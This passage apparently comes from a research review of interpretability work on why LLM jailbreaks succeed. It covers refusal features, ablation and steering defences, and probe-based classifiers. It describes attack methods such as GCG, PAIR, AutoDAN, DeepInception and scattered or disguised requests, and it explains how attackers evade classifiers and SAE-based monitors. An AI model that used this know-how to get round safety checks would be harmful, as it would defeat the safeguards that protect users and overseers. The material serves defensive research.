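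The same problem affects Swain and Dutta's criticality score, since they zero one feature at a time. Zeroing the most critical feature they found in Qwen3-8B left 46% of refusals in place, but that feature may have contributed to those refusals too. They suggest that better-aligned models spread refusal over more features, because ten features in Qwen3-8B flipped 36% of refusals on average and ten in Gemma-2-2B flipped 72%. However, they picked the Gemma features for high criticality and the Qwen features for high CAP scores, which favours a higher flip rate in Gemma.

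It's less certain that the dormant features are backups in the sense of the example. In Llama, 74% of them became active once the researchers ablated the active ones, and nearly all of these did so at the marker that opens every prompt. No user text comes before that marker, so its vector is the same whatever the user asks. Features that become active there must be responding to the ablation and can't be detecting harm in the request. They might still affect refusal, because later tokens can attend to the marker.

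The Gemma evidence fits the idea of a backup better. The dormant features switched on at a wider range of tokens, with only 16% of the activity at the opening marker. Forcing these features to be active during harmless questions made Gemma describe meditation as harmful and, at higher settings, refuse to discuss it. Llama only produced some stray repetitions of "no".

Some dormant features may also become active without the loss of other features. Swain and Dutta found features in Gemma-2-2B that are inactive on the prompt and become active while the model writes its reply. For its analysis of dormant features, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* describes keeping only the prompts where ablating those features alone had an effect. Such an effect would be hard to explain if the features became active only after other features were lost, but it would make sense if they normally become active during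 the reply.

The third stage is another reason not to treat any one list of features as the explanation. In Llama, ablating the active features had produced harmful answers to 372 requests, and ablating only the newly found features did so for 330 of them. It also switched off 12% of the active features on the pruned lists and cut the activation of the rest by 81% on average. So the new features seem to feed into the active ones, and removing either group can end refusal. In Gemma, ablating the new features alone produced harmful answers to only eight requests and hardly affected the active ones. The researchers suspect that Gemma has several separate paths to refusal.

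### Restoring one feature or making six changes

If a jailbreak works by suppressing a safety feature, restoring that feature might bring the refusal back. Swain and Dutta tried this on 182 successful jailbreaks of Gemma-2-2B, holding one feature at the activation it had on the original, refused request. The model refused again in only 27 cases (14.8%). The table shows six of the ten features they tested.

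| What the feature seems to cover | Refusals flipped by zeroing it | Activation, refused request → jailbreak | Refusals restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 85% | 92.4 → 12.9 | 10% |
| Many categories of harm | 64% | 101.5 → 30.2 | 20% |
| Manipulation and deception | 56% | 15.8 → 2.9 | 25% |
| Practical help with crime | 79% | 90.5 → 90.5 | 10% |
| Short harmful commands | 82% | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0% |
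| Nearly every kind of harm | 49% | 1.3 → 24.3 | 30% |

Only the first three features had lost activation on the prompt, so only they had any to restore there. Clamping the last feature to its earlier value lowered its activation on average, yet this restored refusal more often than any other change. The clamp may have had a different effect while the model was writing, or holding any feature at a fixed value may sometimes cause a refusal. Swain and Dutta don't report the same test with random features. With about 18 jailbreaks per feature, many of the differences could also be due to chance.

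They explain the low overall rate by proposing that refusal requires several features at once. Suppose three features each have an activation of 4 and the model refuses when their total is above 8. Removing any one lowers the total from 12 to 8, so the model complies and each feature looks necessary. If a jailbreak instead lowers all three to 1, restoring one to 4 raises the total from 3 to only 6, and the model still complies. Restoring two raises it to 9, and the model refuses.

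Kumar and Ahuja's result seems to be the opposite, but it relied on several changes, which can succeed where one fails, as in the example with three features. Their method, LOCA, restored refusal in Llama with six to eight changes on average. Even in their "Developer Mode" case at layer 11, the best single change was not enough, and it took two.

LOCA can also make a much wider range of changes. Swain and Dutta raised or lowered one feature they had chosen in advance. LOCA selects both a feature and a token according to how much the change should help, and it can raise features that the jailbreak weakened and lower those it strengthened. If an attack weakens a sign of harm and also strengthens a sign of ordinary programming help, reversing it may require a method that can correct both.

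*REINS* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that strengthening refusal features did not reliably produce refusals when a harmful request was inside a complex wrapper, possibly because the features that favour a harmful continuation were still active. Also suppressing those features worked much better.

The two studies also define success differently. Swain and Dutta had a language model judge the reply, whereas Kumar and Ahuja based LOCA's main results on the first token and checked complete replies only after all 20 changes. LOCA's results therefore show that about six changes are enough to restore the opening of a refusal, but not how many it takes to stop the harmful answer. The models differed too, as Swain and Dutta used a base model, while LOCA's results come from chat models with clearer refusals.

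These differences can explain the apparent conflict, but no experiment has separated them. Researchers could apply LOCA's changes one at a time to the same chat model, judge the full reply after each, and compare the results with those from restoring one feature, then two, then several.

### What happens after the first token

A reply can open with a refusal and still end in a harmful answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, followed replies token by token in five older Llama and Vicuna models. They first looked for attention heads and MLP layers that favour refusal words over affirmative ones. The score of a component $c$ on a prompt $x$ is

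$$\mathrm{rs}_c(x) = F_c(x)\cdot u_{\text{refuse}} - F_c(x)\cdot u_{\text{affirm}}.$$

Here $F_c(x)$ is the vector that the component adds to the residual stream. One $u$ vector is the direction that makes a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry", more likely as the next token, and the other does the same for a typical affirmative word, such as "Sure". A high score means the component pushes the model towards refusal.

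Only a few components had a large effect. In Llama-2-7B, one attention head (the "refusal head") stood out for its effect on refusing harmful requests, and another (the "affirmation head") for its effect on answering harmless ones. The next table shows each head's average activity under several attacks, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's normal level on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head's normal level on harmless ones. One of the attacks, DeepInception, places the request inside nested fictional scenes.

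| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |

He et al. conclude that jailbreaks generally suppress refusal components and strengthen affirmative ones. DeepInception fits that description, but GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength, and AutoDAN barely activated the affirmation head. Judging by these two heads, an AutoDAN prompt looks much more like a request the model is about to refuse than one it is about to answer.

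In some cases the model does refuse, but only for a sentence or two. He et al. separate jailbreaks that the model answers directly from those it first declines and then answers. In their AutoDAN example, the reply began with an apology while the refusal head was strongly active. The activity then faded, the model's internal state stopped resembling a refusal, and the model began giving useful information. In a DeepInception example, the refusal head showed little activity throughout.

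The refusal head's fading activity doesn't by itself explain why the model switched from refusing to answering. The head was also most active early in the reply when the model refused a plain harmful request. He and colleagues chose the head for its effect on words like "Sorry", so it may have less effect once the model has apologized. If so, some other component must sustain an ordinary refusal, and a jailbreak might interfere with that component instead. A researcher could test this by keeping the refusal head active after the apology and checking whether the harmful answer still follows.

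LOCA has almost nothing to correct in replies that begin with a refusal, or in some that only appear to. Kumar and Ahuja describe a prompt that asked for several pieces of writing under Roman numerals. The reply opened with the numeral "I", which looked like the start of a refusal because many refusals begin with the word "I". They found that such coincidences were rare for most attack methods but very common for a few.

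Restoring the first token could just add a refusal before the answer, because the jailbreak's text is still in the prompt and can influence every later token. If the jailbreak asks for a disclaimer followed by an answer, a model patched to say "I can't" may still go on to answer.

### Ruling out the effects of disturbance

Steering along random directions also raised harmful compliance in one 2025 study, from 0% to between 1% and 13%, so a change in behaviour alone doesn't prove that a feature is specific to refusal. Random vectors can also make a jailbreak fail by disrupting the model, as they did in Ball and colleagues' experiments. *REINS* reports that some earlier steering methods seemed safe only because the model's output had collapsed into nonsense, which a test that only counts harmful answers would record as a successful defence.

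*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* usefully compares its ablations with removing an equal number of randomly chosen active features for each request. Removing the random features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma, so the features the paper identified were clearly more important than average. But the identified features all came from lists of features close to the refusal direction. Random features from the same layers and equally close to that direction would better test whether the pruning had found the features that matter.

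The researchers also compared the factorization machine with a linear probe. Ablating the features with the largest probe weights unlocked only 101 requests in Llama, far fewer than ablating the features the factorization machine selected. The researchers take this as evidence that refusal features interact non-linearly. But the factorization machine selected features similar to those already known to affect refusal, while the probe selected features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. A feature can be a good sign of harm without contributing to the refusal, so the probe might have done worse even without any interactions.

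Swain and Dutta also repeated their search on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, 33 of the 39 features that passed the ablation test on HarmBench had also passed it on WildJailbreak, the first dataset. The overlap was 15 of 21 in Qwen3-1.7B and 31 of 43 in Llama-3.2-1B. The shared features whose scores they discuss were about equally critical on both datasets. This makes it unlikely that the features matter only because of a peculiarity of WildJailbreak.

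### Whether the features can serve as reasons

A feature can pass these tests and still give a user little insight into why a jailbreak worked. Kumar and Ahuja could not interpret the last patch at layer 3 in the "Developer Mode" example. They found that interpreting Llama's early layers was slow and error-prone in general, and they blame this largely on the SAEs. Gemma-2 was even harder to interpret, which they attribute to its SAE being trained on general text, whereas Llama's was also trained on chat conversations.

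The features in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* pose the same problem on a larger scale. Some had labels about harm or violence, but most had labels about programming and punctuation. The researchers suggest that the features may represent grammar, or that the texts used to label them may have been unsuitable. Labels also reflect only a feature's strongest activity. If a feature is strongly active on brackets in code and moderately active at the end of a harmful request, its label will mention only the code, even if its effect on refusal comes from the weaker activity.

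The researchers also asked three people to assign Llama features to five kinds of unsafe request, using each feature's label and the passages that activated it most. The majority's answers matched the features' actual activity on those requests in only 13.42% of cases. Several features that people had linked to no kind of harm were active on all five kinds of request.

This result may make the labels look worse than they are. The activity-based method counted any activation above zero, so a feature for full stops could count as relevant to every kind of harm. The people who answered "none" may therefore have been right. Either way, a user can't assume that a feature's label describes its role in a refusal.

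The direction a feature writes to the residual stream may not show how it affects refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, the candidate safety features that Swain and Dutta found point slightly towards refusal on average. In Qwen3-8B, the features with the highest CAP scores point away from refusal and towards the direction associated with successful jailbreaks, yet zeroing these features makes the model comply more often. Later components may reverse their effect, or the average directions may be poor guides to single features so late in the model. The finding rests on ten features, but it is a reason not to call something a "refusal feature" because of its direction alone, or a "safety feature" because of one ablation.

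A feature's label may not hold across languages either. In one informal test on Gemma-2-2B-IT, dozens of features were more active before refusals in English. Most of them did not predict refusal in Japanese, Dutch or Spanish, and some were less active before refusals in Japanese. But these differences may be an artifact of the test. It searched about 16,000 features, so some would correlate with refusal in English by chance and fail to do so in another language. It also judged only the first 30 tokens of each reply, so it might have missed Japanese refusals that start with a polite preamble. Ablating the features in each language would show whether their role changes.

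The features named may also depend on the training run that produced the dictionary. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. An explanation that names six features might therefore name mostly different ones after another training run. Intervening on either set could restore refusal, because different sets of directions can produce much the same overall change. Researchers could check for this by training several dictionaries and comparing the explanations, but not by repeating the HarmBench test with the same transcoder.

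### What the dictionary leaves out

When researchers ablate SAE features, they usually leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, the edited activation is

$$\tilde h = W_{\text{dec}}\big(f(h) \odot m\big) + \big(h - W_{\text{dec}} f(h)\big).$$

The vector $f(h)$ contains the feature activations, and the mask $m$ is 0 for each ablated feature and 1 for the others. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The second bracket is the reconstruction error, which the edit leaves unchanged.

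Suppose the projection onto the refusal direction is 10, and the features in the dictionary account for 7 of it. Ablating all of them would still leave 3. If 3 is enough for the model to refuse, the experiment will make the features look unnecessary even though they supply most of the signal. Swain and Dutta note a similar limit in their own work, since a transcoder's error can hide the safety features they are looking for.

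The part of the activations that an SAE leaves unexplained can also affect compliance. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that deliberate changes to the rest of the activations could bring back harmful answers while clamped refusal features stayed close to their set values. These changes worked mostly through the unexplained part. Clamping a feature can therefore change what a model does without blocking every other way of producing the same behaviour.

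## What these explanations can and cannot do for safety

An incomplete explanation of jailbreaks can still be useful, depending on what a developer needs it for. Detecting an attack only requires a signal that usually accompanies attacks. Blocking one requires a change that prevents the harmful answer without making the model worse at other tasks. Predicting new attacks requires an explanation that also holds for prompts nobody has tried. Assuring that a model is safe is the hardest, because the developer has to show that almost no prompt can jailbreak it.

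### Detecting harmful requests

Yin and colleagues built a detector from the signs of harm that survive successful attacks. It runs the model once on a prompt and measures how far each component's output at the end of the instruction points along the refusal direction. It expresses each measurement as $z_k$, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. It then ignores the components that separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly, and averages the $m$ highest scores among the rest:

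$$Z = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{top } m} z_k .$$

The detector flags the prompt if $Z$ is above a threshold. The method trains no weights, but Yin and colleagues tuned $m$ and the threshold for each model.

They tested the detector with seven models on ten datasets, three of which consist of attacks. Their measure, macro-F1, penalizes both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over the datasets, the detector scored between 0.752 with Llama-2-7B and 0.888 with Llama-3-8B, whose own refusals would score 0.797 as a detector. The gains over refusals were larger for models that refuse less reliably. On one set of attacks, Gemma-2B's refusals scored 0.270 and the detector scored 0.976, so the model's activations contained far more information about harm than its replies did.

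The best average is slightly above that of WildGuard (0.880), an existing model trained specifically to classify harmful text, but WildGuard scored higher than the Llama-3 detector on all three sets of attacks. The detector's lead comes from ToxicChat, a large set of ordinary user conversations. Without ToxicChat, WildGuard would average about 0.92 and the detector about 0.91.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The Llama-3 detector passed only 41.8% of the harmless prompts that other researchers had chosen because safety systems tend to refuse them. That is still better than relying on the model's own refusals (32.9%) or on two other methods that need no training.

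The ten datasets also contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, unlike real traffic. A detector that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would score about 0.9 on balanced data. But if only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million prompts it would flag 900 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

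### Probes in a production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in real traffic. An earlier version used one language model to check prompts and another to check replies. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model disguise its answer. The newer classifiers therefore read each reply together with its prompt and keep checking while the model writes. Scattered requests often become easier to detect as the model writes, because it puts the pieces back together in its reply.

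Having a second language model read everything is expensive. A linear probe costs almost nothing, because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. At token $t$ it estimates the probability of harmful content as

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from one or more layers, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ here is the function that turns any number into a probability.

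The training data labels only whole exchanges, so the probe has to learn which tokens matter. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores, $W^\top \psi_t + b$, over a sliding window of tokens, so one odd token is not enough to make an exchange look harmful. If four successive tokens score −2, −3, 7 and −4, the third alone would give a probability of harm above 99%, but the average of −0.5 gives only 38%. They also give more weight in training to the tokens that matter most, so that the probe can treat the start of a text as harmless even if the text becomes harmful later.

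In the final system, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the second-stage probe and classifier make partly different mistakes, so together they can do better than either alone. The system uses about an eighth as much compute as a similar two-stage system without probes. The first stage of the system without probes used 77% of its compute. Eliminating that would have cut the total about fourfold, so some of the saving must come from other changes.

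When Anthropic ran the new system alongside real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attacker found a single jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. Both results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the probes.

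None of this requires an explanation of why jailbreaks succeed. The training labels record whether an exchange contains harmful content, not how the user got the model to produce it. A probe may therefore rely on any cue that accompanies harm, including the phrasing cues that misled the probes in the study by Wang and colleagues. A cue works for detection as long as it keeps accompanying harm, even if it doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

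The signals that help detection most may be poor explanations of why jailbreaks succeed. A sign of harm that is equally strong whether an attack succeeds or fails is ideal for recognising harmful requests, but it can't explain why one attack worked and another didn't. Yin and colleagues can also divide their detector's score among the tokens of the prompt. In a role-play request for a film script, the words that named the film and the script raised the score, while some of the scene-setting lowered it. These token scores explain why the detector flagged the prompt, but not why the model would have complied.

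### Blocking attacks by steering

Some defences based on internal explanations have already come up, including weakening a suffix's hold on attention and training a model to refuse without its usual refusal signal (ReFAT). Assogba and colleagues take another approach with CC-Delta, which steers the model using SAE features. They compare the activations at a harmful request's own tokens with and without a jailbreak wrapper around it. For the $i$-th pair of prompts, the difference is

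$$d^{(i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t \;-\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde z_t ,$$

where $z_t$ contains the SAE feature activations at token $t$ of the plain request, $\tilde z_t$ contains those at the same token inside the wrapper, and $T$ is the number of tokens.

A statistical test then picks out the features that shift consistently in one direction over 2,020 pairs. CC-Delta ranks these features by their median shift relative to how much the shift varies, and keeps the top $n$. While the model runs, CC-Delta encodes each activation $h$ with the SAE, moves the chosen features back by their average shift $\Delta$, decodes the result and adds the reconstruction error. Most of this cancels out:

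$$\tilde h = \big[W_{\text{dec}}(z + \alpha\, m \odot \Delta) + b_{\text{dec}}\big] + \big[h - W_{\text{dec}}z - b_{\text{dec}}\big] = h + \alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}(m \odot \Delta).$$

The mask $m$ selects the features and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The last term is the same for every prompt, so a developer can compute it once and then run the model without the SAE. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cuts the intervention time from 2.2 to 0.08 milliseconds per token.

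CC-Delta adds one fixed vector to the activations, as ordinary steering does, so it doesn't diagnose individual attacks. The SAE only helps to choose a better vector, but that choice matters. When Assogba and colleagues left out the token matching or the statistical test, the model lost more of its usefulness for the same gain in safety.

They tested CC-Delta on twelve fixed attacks, seven of which they hadn't used to choose the features. The table gives safety scores out of 100, and higher scores mean less harmful help. For CC-Delta and ordinary steering, it shows results at the safest settings that lowered none of three other scores (general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency) by more than ten points. For comparison, one column shows a defence that only adds to the prompt a reminder to behave responsibly.

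| Model | No defence | Reminder | Ordinary steering | CC-Delta | Instruction-following, before → with CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 65.7 → 56.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 81.1 → 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 84.5 → 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 80.2 → 72.8 |

CC-Delta did better than ordinary steering on every model, though only barely on Gemma-2-9B. Its main side effect was worse instruction-following, which is unsurprising because many jailbreak wrappers work by giving the model instructions. At its strongest, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score to 99.3, but fluency fell to zero.

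Simpler defences compete well with CC-Delta. The reminder did better than CC-Delta on Llama and barely lowered the other scores. Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave safely while researchers disturb its activations. On Qwen, it scored 79.5 and reduced instruction-following by less than CC-Delta did (3.7 points), although it used about twice as much training data. On the other three models, it was much safer than CC-Delta at these settings but reduced instruction-following by 21 to 67 points.

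Assogba and colleagues also tried PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the model's replies. Llama scored only 17 out of 100 without a defence. CC-Delta raised this to 32 within the ten-point limit, and to 67 when the limit was 25 points. With a commercial moderation filter checking the prompts instead, the score was 36. The comparison favours the filter, because the other scores don't include any harmless prompts it might wrongly block. Still, a developer who can't accept much loss of usefulness might do as well with a filter that uses nothing from inside the model.

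### What the steered features suggest

Assogba and colleagues examined the 25 highest-ranked features in Llama-3.1-8B. All 25 were less active when a jailbreak surrounded the request, and 19 were never active with a jailbreak in the training data. The selection method could also have picked features that became more active, so it didn't guarantee this result. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the harmful request normally activates. This agrees with Swain and Dutta's results for several chat models. However, the features' names, such as health drinks and Java programming, don't explain how the features affect refusal.

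However, the comparison doesn't account for whether the attack worked. CC-Delta learns from prompts alone, so the 2,020 pairs include both failed and successful wrappers. Harmless text around the request might also deactivate some of the same features. CC-Delta can be a useful defence without separating these cases, but its list of features can't yet serve as an explanation of why jailbreaks succeed.

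### Removing a circuit

In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) looked for the connections that Llama-2-7B-chat needs to give an affirmative answer to a jailbreak. Despite the title, they report no detection scores. Their main experiment tests whether removing these connections blocks the attack.

They used suffixes from an improved version of GCG and a method called subnetwork probing. This method learns a mask that switches off as many of the model's connections as possible while the model still gives the affirmative opening. The remaining connections form the circuit. In the main experiment, it contained 5% of the model's 1.6 million connections, or about 80,000.

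Mehrbod and colleagues then did the reverse, removing the circuit while the model wrote its first token and letting the intact model write the rest. With a circuit learned from the first three tokens of the answers, the model refused 80% of attacks on a general set of harmful requests and 48% on a set about hacking and stealing. When they inserted a random first token instead, it refused 30% and 28%. Part of the effect may therefore come from losing the affirmative opening, but removing the circuit clearly has a further effect, at least on the general set.

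It's less clear that the circuit is specific to jailbreaks. Mehrbod and colleagues didn't test the method on harmless requests, and they report that without the circuit, the model nearly always produced the same opening. If that opening leads to a refusal, the model might refuse harmless requests too. When they removed the circuit for the whole reply, the output was nonsense, so the circuit also contains connections the model needs for ordinary writing.

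### Passing activations through an SAE

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) uses a much blunter method, replacing the model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction of them. Unlike CC-Delta, this defence leaves out the reconstruction error, because an adversarial suffix may depend on details that the SAE doesn't preserve.

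The tests covered six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and let the attacker search against the model with the SAE in place. With the SAE, GCG's median success rate fell from 55% to 19%. The rate for BEAST, another suffix search, fell from 19% to 10%, but this was a weak test because in four of the six undefended models, BEAST's suffixes worked less often than the harmful request alone. On a collection of ready-made jailbreak prompts, the average success rate fell from 23% to 16% according to one automated judge and only from 45% to 41% according to another.

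The effect on ordinary performance is the main unknown. Saiyed and colleagues report no standard test of knowledge or reasoning. They measure side effects by how often the model answers harmful requests that have no suffix. This rate rose at some layers, for example to 24% at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. The measure can show whether refusal has weakened, but not whether the model has become worse at harmless tasks.

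Without such a test, it's hard to tell a robust model from a damaged one. In Mistral-7B, the SAE reduced successful GCG attacks from 53% to 16%, but it also reduced harmful answers to plain requests from 49% to 16%. The model may have refused more often, or its answers may have become worse. Sparser SAEs also stopped more of the suffixes taken from attacks on undefended models. Saiyed and colleagues think that sparse features limit what an attack can exploit, but a sparser SAE usually also reconstructs the activations less accurately. Their explanation would be much more convincing if the model's scores on ordinary questions stayed the same as attacks became less successful.

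### Why known attacks may not predict new ones

An explanation based on known attacks describes what those attacks have in common, and it may also apply to new ones. CC-Delta provides some evidence for this. Its features came from five wrappers, yet steering with them also reduced the success of attacks that reword the request completely. But steering can also stop attacks that work through a different mechanism, so a defence can work on new attacks that the explanation doesn't cover. To test whether an explanation can predict new attacks, researchers would have to say in advance which new prompts will succeed. Kirch and colleagues' probes often did this badly for unfamiliar methods.

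In measurements by Saiyed and colleagues, different adversarial suffixes had hardly more of their most active SAE features in common than random texts did. On a scale from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (identical sets), the average overlap was 0.36 for two suffixes, 0.33 for two random texts, and 0.09 for a suffix and a random text. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features, which could serve as a common basis for prediction, but the low overlap of 0.09 shows only that suffixes differ from random text.

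Attackers also don't choose their prompts at random, so a good average result can be misleading. Suppose an explanation covers 99% of the prompts that might work, and a defence based on it stops all of these. An attacker who tries 500 independent prompts would still have a more than 99% chance of finding one that the explanation doesn't cover ($1 - 0.99^{500}$). The attacker needs only one success and can then reuse it. Attackers may also design inputs to mislead a monitor. Earlier work cited by Saiyed and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt can manipulate SAE features.

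### Why a list of features can't show that a model is safe

Suppose a developer finds every feature that was active during a thousand successful jailbreaks and changes the model so that none of those features can cause a harmful answer. This would be good evidence that those thousand prompts no longer work, but a safe model must also resist jailbreaks that weren't tested.

Features that were inactive during the test might matter on other prompts. Harmful answers could also have backup features, like the apparent backups for refusal in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. Testing features one at a time would miss those that work only in combination, and testing every combination isn't practical, since a dictionary of 65,000 features has more than two billion pairs. The list also leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

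An explanation can more easily show that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. If deleting one direction from a model's activations makes it answer most harmful requests, the developer knows from that one result that refusal depends on something an attack might suppress. Failing to find other weaknesses doesn't show that there are none.

Testing with human attackers doesn't provide certainty either, but it measures how much effort an attack takes. Before adding probes, Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards for jailbreaks of their two-stage system. Participants submitted 569,000 queries and found five serious vulnerabilities, but no single jailbreak that got the system to answer every target question in nearly full detail. Experts outside the reward programme later found such jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. The first result was accurate for the people and methods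 in the test, but it didn't prove that no such jailbreak existed.

### Larger models, longer conversations and agents

Most of the causal experiments used open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, short prompts with a single user message, and SAEs or transcoders that other researchers had published. These choices affect what researchers can find. For example, Assogba and colleagues had an SAE for only one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, so they couldn't check whether another layer would have worked better.

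Some studies have included larger models. Arditi and colleagues tested their refusal direction on models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Saiyed and colleagues inserted an SAE into a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Yin and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of Llama-3-70B, but only 40 of about 10,000 attacks met their criteria, far fewer than for the smaller models. When a model resists attacks better, researchers have fewer successful attacks to study, and those may be unusual.

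Constitutional Classifiers++ shows that probes are practical on a commercial system, but it tests how well the classifiers catch harmful content, not which internal changes cause a jailbreak to succeed. Outside researchers can't easily test for these causes, because ablation and patching require access to a model's activations, which companies don't usually provide for their most capable models.

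Agents would require different experiments as well as more access. An agent works in many steps, reading files or web pages and using tools. The attack might be in one of those pages instead of the user's message, and the harm might come from a series of actions that each look harmless. LOCA and CC-Delta both compare the attack with a plain version of the harmful request, which may not exist here. The first token of a reply would be a poor measure of the attack's success if the agent starts with an ordinary tool call and does something harmful twenty steps later. A researcher could instead run the agent twice on the same task, with and without the attack in one of the pages, and find the step where its actions first differ. The researcher could then patch activations between the two runs at that step.
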